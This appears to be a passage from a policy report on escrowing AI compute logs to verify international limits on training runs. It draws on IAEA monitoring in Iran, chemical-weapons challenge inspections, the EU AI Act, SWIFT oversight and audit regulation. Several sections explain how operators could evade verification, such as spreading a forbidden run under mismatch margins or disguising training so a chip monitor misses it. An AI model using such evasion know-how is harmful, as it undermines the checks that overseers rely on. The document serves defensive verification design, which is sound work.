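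In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA reported hits on a building at the Tehran Research Center and on a centrifuge workshop in Isfahan. Three years earlier, inspectors had left recordings at the Tehran center and at two Isfahan workshops. It is not publicly known whether the recordings were still there or whether they survived. A copy stored in a neutral country would not have been exposed to the strikes.

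By June 2026 the IAEA could give no information about Iran's current stock of centrifuges, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It had also lost track of the enriched uranium, which inspectors had been able to check until the bombing. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in November Iran told the agency it would not discuss monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack. Six days after that report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

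### A political condition for release

Iran's condition for releasing the recordings varied. In February 2021 the AEOI demanded the full removal of sanctions. Davenport describes the condition as the restoration of the 2015 deal. According to Crisis Group, Iran's envoy later said that the IAEA would not receive the memory cards until Iran resumed carrying out the deal. Meeting the first condition depended mainly on the United States, the second on several governments, and the third on Iran itself.

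None of the conditions for release depended on what the recordings showed or what inspectors found elsewhere. Strong evidence that Iran was hiding centrifuges would not have given the agency a better claim to the recordings. If Iran had made only what it declared, the recordings that could have cleared it would also have stayed under seal. If they showed a violation, Iran had an extra reason not to meet the conditions.

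The condition also gave Iran leverage, because the threat to erase the recordings put pressure on the Western governments whose sanctions it wanted removed. Those governments needed an account of the centrifuges Iran had made since February 2021 before they could be confident in a restored deal. An American diplomat told the agency's board in September 2021 that restoring the deal would be "far more difficult" if the agency could not recover its knowledge.

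Iran could use even permission to maintain the cameras as leverage. A European official told Davenport that without the agreement of 12 September, a board resolution censuring Iran had been "a near certainty". Iran avoided the resolution by allowing inspectors to change the storage media, and two weeks later it turned them away from Karaj.

But the recordings' bargaining value may also have protected them, since they would have been worth nothing in a negotiation once erased. Iran did not carry out its threat to erase everything after three months, and in November 2022 the agency was still describing the data as under seal in Iran.

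Under a similar condition for compute logs, a state might keep its laboratories' logs and promise to release them when a rival lifted its export controls on chips. The rival would then get the logs after relations had improved, but would have no right to them when it had good reason to suspect a forbidden training run.

### The case for preserving the recordings

Grossi defended the arrangement as "a stopgap" to give diplomats time. The Iran Primer's *Iran, Nuclear Watchdog Reach Deal on Monitoring* quotes him as saying that the agency could put together the "jigsaw puzzle" of its monitoring data if diplomats restored the deal.

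This was a reasonable defence in February 2021. The alternative was probably to have no recordings from those sites, and talks on restoring the deal began that April. In June 2022, after the loss at Karaj, the agency still thought the recordings could help it test whether Iran's declarations were consistent with the other evidence.

Grossi went too far when he said on 12 September 2021 that "there will not have been a gap". Five days earlier, the agency had reported that one recording from Karaj was missing and that it had no replacement cameras there. The arrangement also depended on the cameras running until a deal was reached. They stopped after less than 16 months, more than four years ago.

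Preserving the recordings was better than having none, but a duplicate set stored in a neutral country under both sides' seals would have been safer. Iran could still have kept the agency from watching the recordings, but it could not have destroyed every copy. It might have refused this arrangement, since pictures from inside its workshops could help an enemy plan an attack.

### How the agency protects what it learns

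The IAEA normally receives much confidential information from the states it inspects. Its model safeguards agreement, from the early 1970s, requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not pass what it learns to other governments, though it may give its board specific information needed to apply the agreement. Only agency staff who need the information for their work may see it.

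A state can ask inspectors to read especially sensitive design information on its premises. The agency then receives no copy, but the state must keep the documents available in case inspectors need to read them again. A company could ask for the same arrangement for mchen's train.py. Inspectors would then depend on the company to keep the file, as they do with operator-held logs.

A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, requires a strict confidentiality system that the agency's board approves and reviews periodically. The system includes rules for handling information, employment conditions for staff and procedures for breaches. The protocol also provides for managed access, which lets a state cover sensitive equipment, for example, as long as inspectors can still do their job. States can also reject individual inspectors to protect themselves from suspected spies, but this can also exclude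 people who know the sites well, as happened when Iran barred several experienced inspectors in 2023.

Information becomes harder to protect once the agency shares it with governments. The Associated Press quoted the confidential report of November 2026 on the day the agency sent it to member states. Such reports contain much less detail than inspectors' files, and the board often releases them within days anyway. But a custodian that sent dozens of governments a report with details from mchen's job could expect journalists and competitors to see it soon.

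That month, Iran also complained to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program. It asked the agency to prevent anyone from disclosing or misusing what inspectors knew. Employees of a custodian for AI logs could receive similar offers, so the custodian should not rely on their loyalty alone.

### Proposals for an international AI agency

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, wrote that the most advanced AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA, with powers to inspect systems and require audits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter system in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction.

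The proposed agreement would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms could later reduce the number of inspections.

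Under the plan, as in nuclear safeguards, inspectors would track a scarce physical input, visit declared sites and use tamper-resistant equipment. The plan would also include challenge inspections, as the chemical weapons treaty does. But an executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, whereas the IAEA answers to a board of 35 states. The plan also supports separate verification by the two powers, so they would not have to rely entirely on a neutral agency.

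This might make the agreement easier for the two governments to trust, but it would also make secrets harder to protect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Under a rule like the IAEA's, the inspectors could keep the raw logs and give the council only the findings it needed. Each government would then have to trust the inspectors' judgment or have its own experts take part in a sealed review.

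An AI agency would also have much less time to deal with a gap in monitoring. An H100 running at half its rated speed for low-precision arithmetic can do about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach the proposed limit of 10^24 operations in about 28 hours. In 2022 the IAEA thought it might be able to tolerate a gap of three to four weeks, but in three weeks the 10,000 chips could complete 18 training runs of that size. Inspectors could count the chips again afterwards, but they might never find every copy of the models. An AI agency would therefore need an automatic alarm when a log stopped, and inspectors who could reach the site within hours.

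## Which events should open the logs

A sensor can alert inspectors within seconds that something may be wrong in a data centre, but an alert does not necessarily justify reading the raw logs. Older arrangements set very different conditions for release. A software customer gets the source code if the supplier fails and does not object to the release, investigators often need a judge's order to see a tax return, and Iran tied the release of its nuclear monitoring recordings to sanctions relief.

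The best proof that a job broke a rule is in the escrowed compute log itself, so the release conditions have to rest on outside evidence, such as a total that does not add up or an employee's statement.

### Eight possible release conditions

In the table below, the arbitrator is a neutral person or panel whom both sides accepted when they signed the agreement.

| Event | Who has to show what, and to whom | What the release covers |
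|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Nobody has to show anything | The rows drawn, in a sealed review |
| Mismatch between declared and measured computing | The verifier shows the arbitrator a gap larger than the agreed margin | Totals for the chips and hours in question, then their rows if the gap remains |
| Serious incident | The victim, the operator or the verifier shows the arbitrator that harm occurred and that the operator's chips were probably involved | Jobs that ran the suspected system in a set period |
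| Whistleblower's report | An employee gives the arbitrator a specific claim that the log could confirm or refute | The rows that would settle the claim |
| Court order | A party to a case, or a prosecutor, meets the court's legal test | The rows the judge orders, under a protective order |
| Insolvency | The custodian confirms the court filing to the verifier | No raw rows, unless another condition is met |
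| Refusal to cooperate | The custodian shows the arbitrator that the operator missed a deadline after a written warning | The rows needed to answer the original question |
| The operator's wish to clear its name | The operator gives the arbitrator the accusation and a question that would settle it | Rows that the reviewers choose |

Random sampling can be routine because it doesn't imply that anyone is suspected of wrongdoing. Neither side should control the draw, so each can choose a secret number and give the other its fingerprint before the operator deposits the log. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which rows the reviewers open. If a side won't reveal its number, that counts as refusing to cooperate.

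The sample can be small if the penalty is large. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating is unprofitable if the chance of detection times the cost of getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a forbidden run is worth $1 billion to a company and getting caught would cost it $5 billion, the chance of detection has to exceed 20 percent. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips over two weeks, Mchen's job took 2.9 percent of the GPU-hours, so ten draws weighted by GPU-hours would have a 25 percent chance of including it. Treating that as the chance of detection assumes that the job is in the log and that the reviewers recognize what it was.

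A mismatch can reveal jobs that are not in the log, but the agreement has to carefully set how large a mismatch it allows. At the speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10^24 operations takes about 278,000 hours of H100 time. A 2 percent margin for 10,000 H100s over two weeks would allow 67,200 unexplained hours. An operator could not hide the whole run in one two-week period, but could spread it over five. The agreement therefore needs a second margin for the running total over several months.

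Some mismatches have innocent causes. According to *GPUAlert* (2026), roughly two in five jobs on large GPU clusters fail before they finish. Logs should record when each job actually stopped, because planned hours alone would overstate the computing these jobs used.

After an incident, the release should cover an agreed period and follow links between jobs for only a set number of steps. In searches that followed links between telephone records, a single approval could reach millions of records. The arbitrator could extend the period if the first rows released pointed to earlier activity.

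Whistleblowers can point to a row in the logs that no sensor would flag. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective for many kinds of claim. But if the verifier requests only the reported row, the request can help the company identify the whistleblower. If only four people knew what rlopez's evals.py did, the company would suspect those four. The agreement could let the verifier add a few rows of its choice to every routine sample without giving reasons. The verifier could then include a whistleblower's row among them, and the company would not know whether anyone had reported it.

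A court can order the logs released whether or not the escrow agreement provides for it, so the agreement can only settle how the custodian responds. An order that has to go to more than one body at least leaves more of a record. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system that links AI agents to their owners' legal identities. One government agency holds the identity and another holds the link to the agent, so a legal authority has to compel both to identify the owner. He, Shan and colleagues argue that this leaves a procedural record in two places, but concede that a state able to compel both agencies can still identify the owner.

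Insolvency matters less here than in software escrow, because a verifier does not need the records to keep a business running. The custodian should keep the old logs. If whoever takes over the chips stops making deposits, the refusal condition applies.

An operator that wants to clear its name might show only the log rows that help it, so the reviewers should choose the rows. The operator should agree before the review that they may publish the findings, so that it can't withdraw if the findings look bad. The operator also cannot waive its customers' privacy, so their conversations should stay in the sealed room.

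### Why a sensor alarm should not open raw logs

Kimpson's current sensor missed none of the hidden training, so an alarm might look like an ideal release condition. But at its rate of one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, sensors on 10,000 GPUs would raise

10,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 27,000 false alarms a day.

A rate based on one alarm is very uncertain. If false alarms occur independently, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 700 to 150,000 a day. The alarm also came while the chip was idle. Kimpson tested the monitor on less than half an hour of permitted customer service, and it raised no alarm. That result rules out only rates above about 6.3 an hour per chip, or 1.5 million a day if all 10,000 chips were serving customers.

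If each alarm opened one hour of one chip's log, 27,000 alarms a day would let the verifier see about 11 percent of the day's chip time. A permitted job that occupied 4,000 chips for a day would set off about 11,000 alarms, so the verifier could look into almost every large job the company ran. In Kimpson's design the verifier owns the sensor, so it would also have a reason to make the sensor too sensitive.

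An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, not that it was training a model. When the chip did ordinary computing unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

Software can dismiss some alarms before anybody sees them. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026) describes a monitoring system for large computing clusters that flagged a GPU machine when its power use rose from 690 watts to bursts of about 915, just after a job had started. The system then found that the machine's behavior was routine and that the readings made physical sense, so it alerted nobody. A verifier could not rely on such a check if the job records came from the operator, who could list hidden training as a routine job.

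Looking for alarms on many chips at once would be safer, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for hours. That would remove most isolated false alarms, but a software update could still trigger false alarms on chips throughout a building. Kimpson tested only one chip, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often this would happen.

A lack of alarms should not prevent the logs from being released when another release condition is met. One faulty version of Kimpson's monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work. The verifier can test for such a fault by running known training on the chip, but ordinary training may be too easy a test. When Kimpson mixed some training into the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor still flagged over 99 percent of ordinary training but missed all of a disguised run.

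### Four steps from an alarm to a release

An alarm should instead start an inquiry that reveals more only as the evidence gets stronger.

1. **Explanation.** The verifier tells the operator which chips and hours are in question. The operator preserves the records and explains what the chips were doing, without showing any raw rows.
2. **Aggregate recheck.** The custodian or an auditor recalculates the totals for those chips and compares them with bills, power readings and customer traffic. The verifier sees only the totals.
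3. **Sealed review of named records.** Reviewers open the rows for the hours that remain unexplained and answer a fixed question, such as whether the job trained a model.
4. **Wider release.** If the answer indicates a violation, or the reviewers cannot reach one, the arbitrator can let named officials or experts read specific rows outside the sealed room.

Suppose the company had labeled mchen's job as customer service and sensors raised alarms on all 4,000 of its chips. The company might say that demand had been unusually high. The recheck would then find no customers who had paid for 96,000 GPU-hours. In the sealed room, the reviewers would read train.py and report that the job trained a model. A regulator might need to see the row only after that, to decide on a penalty or find out where the model had gone.

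A proposed check on exported chips could serve as a model for the recheck. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), cloud providers report each customer's computing to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor twice a year. They calculate it from allocation logs, bills and usage records as

computing = peak speed × utilization × active time × number of chips.

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job uses, and it is easy to get wrong. If one party assumes 40 percent and the other 30, their compute totals differ by a quarter even when they agree on every chip-hour. The recheck should therefore compare chip-hours first. It would also have to run within about a day of an alarm, since half a year is too long to wait.

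Random samples go straight to a sealed review without an initial request for an explanation, and a well-documented incident can too. A whistleblower's report should also go to sealed review first, because an early request for an explanation could expose the source.

### Documents, logs and source code under the EU's AI Act

European law also makes some records harder to obtain than others. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must give an authority the necessary documents on a "reasoned request". The authority can obtain the system's automatically generated logs in the same way, if the company controls them, and does not have to ask for the documents first.

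The Act protects source code more strongly than documentation and data. *Article 74*, which the European Commission publishes online, gives market surveillance authorities full access to documentation and to training and test data where their tasks require it. They can see source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and audits based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. If an escrow agreement followed the same order, officials could open the dataset web-mix-v9 before the training script train.py. But a competitor might pay as much for the data as for the code, so the agreement should protect both equally.

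The Act's logs also differ from compute logs in that they record what an AI system does in use, not which jobs ran on the chips. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, explains that in July 2026 the EU delayed the logging duty for many high-risk uses until December 2027. The Act, whose text is in the ETO AGORA collection of AI policies, also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Rival states could not copy this exemption, because either could call a forbidden training run military.

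General-purpose models, such as large language models, have separate rules. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the EU's AI Office evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or if the information it has requested is insufficient. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. The office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first.

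The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the access to include the source code, the model's weights and the machines that host the model, if this suits the aims of the evaluation. The Commission can also make the company turn off logging that would track what the evaluators do. This protects the evaluation but removes a check on the evaluators. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests recording who inspected which evidence and when. An escrow could provide both protections if the custodian held this record during the review and gave it to the operator afterwards.

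In an urgent case, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding, before it opens formal proceedings. An escrow agreement could similarly let the arbitrator pause a suspected training run during the recheck. If the pause proved mistaken, the company would lose some chip time, for which the verifier could compensate it, but opening the logs could reveal a trade secret, and that can't be undone.

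### Challenge inspections of suspected chemical weapons sites

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless enough states vote to stop it. A member that doubts another's compliance can ask for an explanation, which is due within ten days. It can also request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, but must supply the information behind its suspicion. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at the point of entry.

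The treaty's executive council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which it can do only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If the council reaches no decision, the inspection goes ahead. Inspectors must be as unintrusive as the job allows, and the accused state can protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The council later reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, considers making it pay some of the cost.

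States have been reluctant to use this power, and none requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, instead of launching airstrikes a week later. A challenge is a public accusation, and finding nothing would embarrass the accuser. A verifier of compute logs might hesitate for the same reason, which further supports routine sampling.

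The voting rule would also need changes for an AI agreement. The council in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would start with the United States and China as its first members. If one accused the other before anyone else had joined, nobody would be left to vote, so an arbitrator would have to decide. Ten days would also be too long to wait for an explanation, because a large cluster can finish a forbidden run quickly. A limit of 12 or 24 hours would be better.

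### Silence, objections and vetoes

If the operator or the arbitrator does not answer in time, the agreement has to treat the silence as either permission or refusal. The better default depends on how much harm a mistaken release would do. Let *p* be the chance that the suspicion is correct, *V* the harm from missing a violation and *L* the harm from opening an innocent operator's records. Releasing the records causes less expected harm than withholding them if

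*p* > *L* / (*L* + *V*).

If missing a violation is 100 times as harmful as a mistaken sealed review, the review is worthwhile when the suspicion has more than about a 1 percent chance of being correct. If a mistaken wider release does half as much harm as a missed violation, the chance has to exceed about 33 percent. These numbers are invented, but a sealed review will nearly always do much less damage than a wider release. If the arbitrator doesn't respond, the agreement should therefore allow a sealed review but not a wider release. To keep a slow arbitrator from blocking a wider release indefinitely, the agreement could pass the decision to a named substitute after a few days.

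The operator should be able to object to a sealed review but not to veto it, because a guilty operator would always use a veto. The operator could argue that the question is too broad or that a reviewer is not independent. The Commission's implementing regulation gives AI companies a similar right to submit reasons for doubting an outside expert's independence. Objections should have a short deadline, and the arbitrator should be able to replace a reviewer without restarting the process.

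Between rival states, the operator's government will probably refuse to join without a veto over wider releases. The agreement could still discourage its use. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused state can turn away the accuser's observer, but the final inspection report must record the refusal. An agreement on compute logs could likewise require any veto to be recorded, and it could let the verifier suspend some of its own commitments until the two sides settled the dispute.

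### Emergency access and notice

In an emergency, such as an AI agent still attacking hospitals or a forbidden model being copied to another country, even a day may be too long to wait. One member of the arbitration panel could then approve a sealed review alone, and the full panel would check the decision within a week. If the panel found that there had been no emergency, the reviewers would destroy their working copies and the verifier would pay the operator's costs. A verifier that repeatedly misused this fast procedure could lose the right to use it.

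Emergency approval should not cover a wider release, because a later review cannot undo the disclosure. The reviewers can still tell responders what they need to know to stop the harm, such as which machines to disconnect.

How much notice the operator should get depends on where the records are. If a custodian holds the full logs, early notice does little harm, because the operator can no longer change them. If the operator holds the logs and the verifier has only fingerprints, notice gives a guilty operator time to delete the evidence. In that case, the verifier should require the records within an hour or two, or send inspectors to secure the storage before asking for them. A visit to inspect the chips also needs short notice, since an operator can stop a job in seconds.

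### Deletion dates and other uses

A release condition is useless if the custodian deletes the logs before anyone can meet it. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its incidents, so a six-month archive would have been too short. The Commission's implementing regulation sets time limits on fining AI companies, and an escrow should keep logs at least as long as the verifier can impose a penalty. Transcripts take up far more space than job entries and are more sensitive for customers, so the custodian could, for example, delete transcripts after one year and job entries after three.

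A pending request should block deletion only of the rows it might cover. If it blocked all deletion, a verifier could preserve the whole archive indefinitely by always having one request open. The arbitrator should have to renew each hold every few months, and the custodian should delete the rows when the hold ends.

The agreement must also specify what else the recipients may do with released rows. EU rules require sharing in some cases and restrict use in others. Article 74 of the AI Act requires market surveillance authorities to report each year any information that may interest competition authorities. But if the Commission brings a case against a company and shows it the case file, the company may use those documents only in that case or related ones under the Act.

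The narrower rule suits compute logs better, because operators will resist every release if a safety inquiry can turn into a competition or copyright case. In a sealed review, the rule can be enforced by limiting what leaves the room. Reviewers who noticed pirated books in web-mix-v9 while checking whether mchen's job was a forbidden training run would still report only whether it was. After a wider release, compliance depends on penalties and the recipients' good faith. The agreement could make one exception, for signs of an imminent threat to life, which reviewers would have to take to the arbitrator instead of contacting another agency themselves.

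## Who should hold the logs, and who checks the holder

The holder must keep the logs safe for years, release them when someone meets a condition for release, and refuse all other requests. An audit firm, a non-profit evaluator, a cloud provider, a government agency or an international body could do this. Several holders could also share the key to encrypted logs. The ratings below are subjective judgments.

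| Candidate | Independent of the operator | Able to resist its own government | Technical skill | Security against theft | Power to compel deposits | Survival of cuts or new leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit firm or non-profit | Fair | Weak | Strong | Fair | By contract only | Fair |
| Cloud provider | Weak | Weak | Strong | Strong | For chips it rents out | Strong |
| Domestic agency | Strong, except for state projects | Weak | Fair | Fair | By law | Weak |
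| International body | Strong | Fair | Weak at first | Unproven | By treaty, if states comply | Fair |
| Several holders of a split key | Strong | Strong if they are in different countries | Mixed | Strong for the key | Only through a law or treaty | Strong |

### The best case for each candidate

An audit firm would understand the logs it held, so its staff might notice that a deposit mentions the dataset web-mix-v9 but contains no logs of the jobs that built it. Such firms are also used to keeping the secrets of competing clients. A non-profit such as METR, which takes no payment for its work, has less reason to please an operator, although it has relied on free computing from OpenAI.

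An auditor also has a reputation to lose. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, illustrates this in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed as a result. But Andersen's staff also shredded Enron documents in late 2001, as federal officials began to investigate. A firm that audits an operator should therefore not hold that operator's logs.

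Cloud providers are very good at storing data. They know how many chip-hours a developer has rented, so they could check a deposit against their own bills, and they could make deposits a condition of renting. However, the largest ones have invested in AI developers or compete with them. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators can demand data that an American provider controls even if it is stored abroad. Providers' security is also imperfect. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read American officials' email. A provider with no stake in the operator could sensibly be used to store only encrypted logs, without the key. It could still lose or withhold the logs, but it could not read them.

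A domestic agency is the only candidate that can force a company to deposit its logs and fine it for stopping. It can also hire staff with security clearances and get warnings of attacks from intelligence agencies. In the United States, the obvious choice would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and have it lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology.

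IFP also wants policymakers to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. A government archive of every leading company's training methods might well be misused, since even the strict law on tax records did not prevent their transfer to ICE. An agency's priorities can also change quickly. CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the new administration renamed it and gave it a different mission.

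An international body suits agreements between states, because neither side would accept the other's agency. Host countries usually agree that an international organization's archives are inviolable, so a local court could not seize the logs as evidence. But the body would start with few AI experts and depend on its members for money and access. The World Health Organization lost its largest funder when the United States left in January 2026, and the IAEA could not make Iran hand over its recordings.

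Splitting the key removes the need for one holder that everybody trusts. A paper by He and colleagues suggests that the choice between state escrow and a cryptographic split should depend partly on whether private companies or the state pose the greater threat. Their own example, the Chinese system for identifying the owners of AI agents, keeps both halves of the information within one government, and one of the four researchers works for one of the two agencies involved.

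Even when the key is split, someone has to store the encrypted logs and someone has to decide when to release them. Different bodies can do these jobs. For example, a cloud provider could store the logs, with a copy kept elsewhere, while five other organizations held shares of the key and an arbitrator decided on releases. A law or treaty would make the deposits mandatory.

Splitting the key works best between countries. If any three of five holders can unlock the logs, at least three would have to be abroad to keep the key out of any one government's control. Congress would probably refuse to let the keys to American companies' logs be held overseas. A purely domestic scheme would have to rely on courts, public reporting and deletion dates for protection against its own government.

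### One custodian for several rivals

If six AI companies used the same custodian, one break-in could expose all their training methods. Giving each company its own custodian would not reduce the average loss, however. Suppose every custodian has a 2 percent chance of a serious breach each year. With one custodian, there is a 2 percent chance of losing six companies' logs. With six, the chance of losing at least one company's logs is

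1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.114, or 11.4 percent,

but most breaches expose only one company. On average, thieves get 0.12 companies' logs a year in both cases.

A shared archive would attract more determined attackers than separate archives would, but its owner could spend six times as much on defending it. A single theft of every company's logs would also be much worse than several smaller thefts if a foreign government could combine the companies' methods. Using a separate key for each company's logs would give much of the benefit of separate custodians without duplicating the buildings and guards.

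A custodian shared by several companies would be harder for any one of them to influence. If six companies paid equal fees and one left, the custodian would lose a sixth of its income, whereas a custodian with one client would lose all of it. A shared custodian could also compare logs. If one company rented chips from another, the hours in their two logs should match, and a mismatch might mean that one of them had left out a job.

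The same knowledge could help the companies collude. An employee of the custodian who saw that every company had cut its research could tell all of them, and they might agree to keep prices up or delay a product. Staff should therefore work on one company's logs at a time and compare companies only in a sealed review. A company with a large stake in a rival should have no say in choosing the custodian's managers.

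### The laboratory that Huawei owned

Even a custodian that depends on the operator can produce unwelcome findings if outsiders supervise it closely. In 2010 the Chinese equipment maker Huawei opened a laboratory in Banbury, England, to examine the hardware and software it sold to British telephone companies. Huawei owned the laboratory and paid its staff, who held British security clearances.

A British parliamentary committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded by setting up an oversight board, which first reported in 2015. A senior official from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked whether the laboratory was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters, and the board published the conclusions. The auditors found no major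 problem.

In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks of Huawei's equipment. Its 2019 report described serious defects in how Huawei wrote software. The laboratory also could not show in general that the source code it had read was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's software build process did not give repeatable results.

Huawei's ownership of the laboratory did not keep bad news from the public, probably largely because the official chair did not need Huawei's approval to publish. But the yearly audit tested only whether the laboratory was independent. An independent custodian of compute logs could still be unable to tell whether its logs described what the chips had done, so inspectors would have to check the tests it runs on deposited logs as well as its finances.

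The arrangement also depended on politics. In July 2020, the British government ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, after new American sanctions cut Huawei off from some chip suppliers.

### Overseers who can stop a search

Ernst & Young looked at the laboratory once a year, but overseers at the US Treasury check searches of bank data as analysts make them. After the attacks of September 2001, the Treasury began demanding records from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. SWIFT complied but obtained the right to place its own representatives where the searches took place. They could see each search and the reason for it, and could stop the search.

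The Treasury also agreed to an outside auditor, Booz Allen Hamilton, the firm that later employed Charles Littlejohn. After newspapers revealed the program in 2006, privacy groups complained that Booz Allen did too much work for the American government to be independent.

Under an agreement with the EU that took effect in August 2010, the European Commission appoints one of the overseers. Before running a search, an analyst must have information linking its subject to terrorism. The overseers can ask for more justification and block any search that seems to break this rule, and they have blocked some for being too broad.

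A second check applies to the data sent to the Treasury. Europol, the EU's police agency, has to confirm that each American request is as narrow as possible. This check worked poorly at first. In March 2011 Europol's data protection supervisors reported that the written requests were too abstract to judge and that Europol had approved them partly on the basis of spoken explanations, which nobody could audit afterwards.

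The overseers can see only searches of the Treasury's own database. In 2013 news organizations reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had also been getting into SWIFT's network directly. The European Parliament called on the Commission to suspend the agreement, but the Commission kept it in force.

A compute-log escrow could let the operator and the verifier each station an overseer with the custodian. The operator's overseer should be able to pause a search, perhaps for a day, and send it to the arbitrator, but not block it permanently. This would work only while searches were rare, because nobody could think about each one at a volume like ICE's 1.28 million requests.

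### How often inspectors find bad audits

The United States created a permanent inspector of auditors after Enron. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) gets its money from fees on public companies and brokers, not from the audit firms it inspects. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Every year the PCAOB inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years.

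Its inspectors reopen individual audits and ask whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. They often find that it did not.

| Year of inspection | All firms inspected | The four largest firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 46% of audits deficient | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |

A company's accounts can be correct even when its audit is deficient. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rate for all audits is probably lower than the rate for those inspected. Even so, these audit firms have had inspectors for two decades and work to detailed standards. A new custodian with neither would probably make more mistakes, and nobody would know how many until an inspector examined its files.

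Inspectors need supervision too. Between 2015 and 2017, staff and former staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board gave the accounting firm KPMG confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG used the lists to review and improve its paperwork for those audits, and it paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An inspector of custodians should wait until the day of the visit to select records at random for testing, so that nobody can leak the selection in advance.

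The board was also nearly abolished in 2025. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have moved its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Senate dropped that provision because it broke a procedural rule for budget bills.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say on its standards. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published assessments of auditors' work. The non-profit could also inspect custodians, but it would need different specialists, because judging a safety test takes different skills from protecting an archive.

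### A record of every access

Inspectors can check much more if the custodian cannot alter its access records without detection. Each time somebody opens, searches or copies a log, the custodian's system should add an entry with the person, the time, the rows and the approval. It then hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single fingerprint covers the whole record. The custodian publishes this fingerprint every day, so inspectors can detect any later change to an old entry.

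An operator can check one entry without seeing the whole record. If there are a million entries, the custodian can prove that a particular one is included by showing about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A dishonest custodian could still show the operator one version of the record and the verifier another, so the operator and verifier should compare their daily fingerprints.

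The custodian's record covers only access through its own software, so an administrator who copied a disk would leave no entry. If the decryption key were split among several holders, the copied disk would be unreadable without their shares, and each holder could record when it used its share. A release that needed three shares would then leave three records, and no single holder could erase them all.

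Somebody also has to read the entries. A list of Littlejohn's searches would have helped only if a person or program had noticed how broad they were.

Inspectors can test the custodian as well as read its records:

- **Test deposits.** An operator leaves a day's rows out of a deposit, by arrangement with the inspector, to see whether the custodian reports the gap. The inspector can also ask the custodian to restore a file from two years ago.
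- **Test requests.** The inspector sends requests with a flaw, such as an expired approval or a missing signature. If the custodian would wrongly grant one flawed request in ten, 20 tests would have an 88 percent chance of catching it at least once.
- **Planted rows.** The operator adds an invented job with a dataset name that appears nowhere else. If the name turns up at a competitor or for sale online, somebody has leaked the log.

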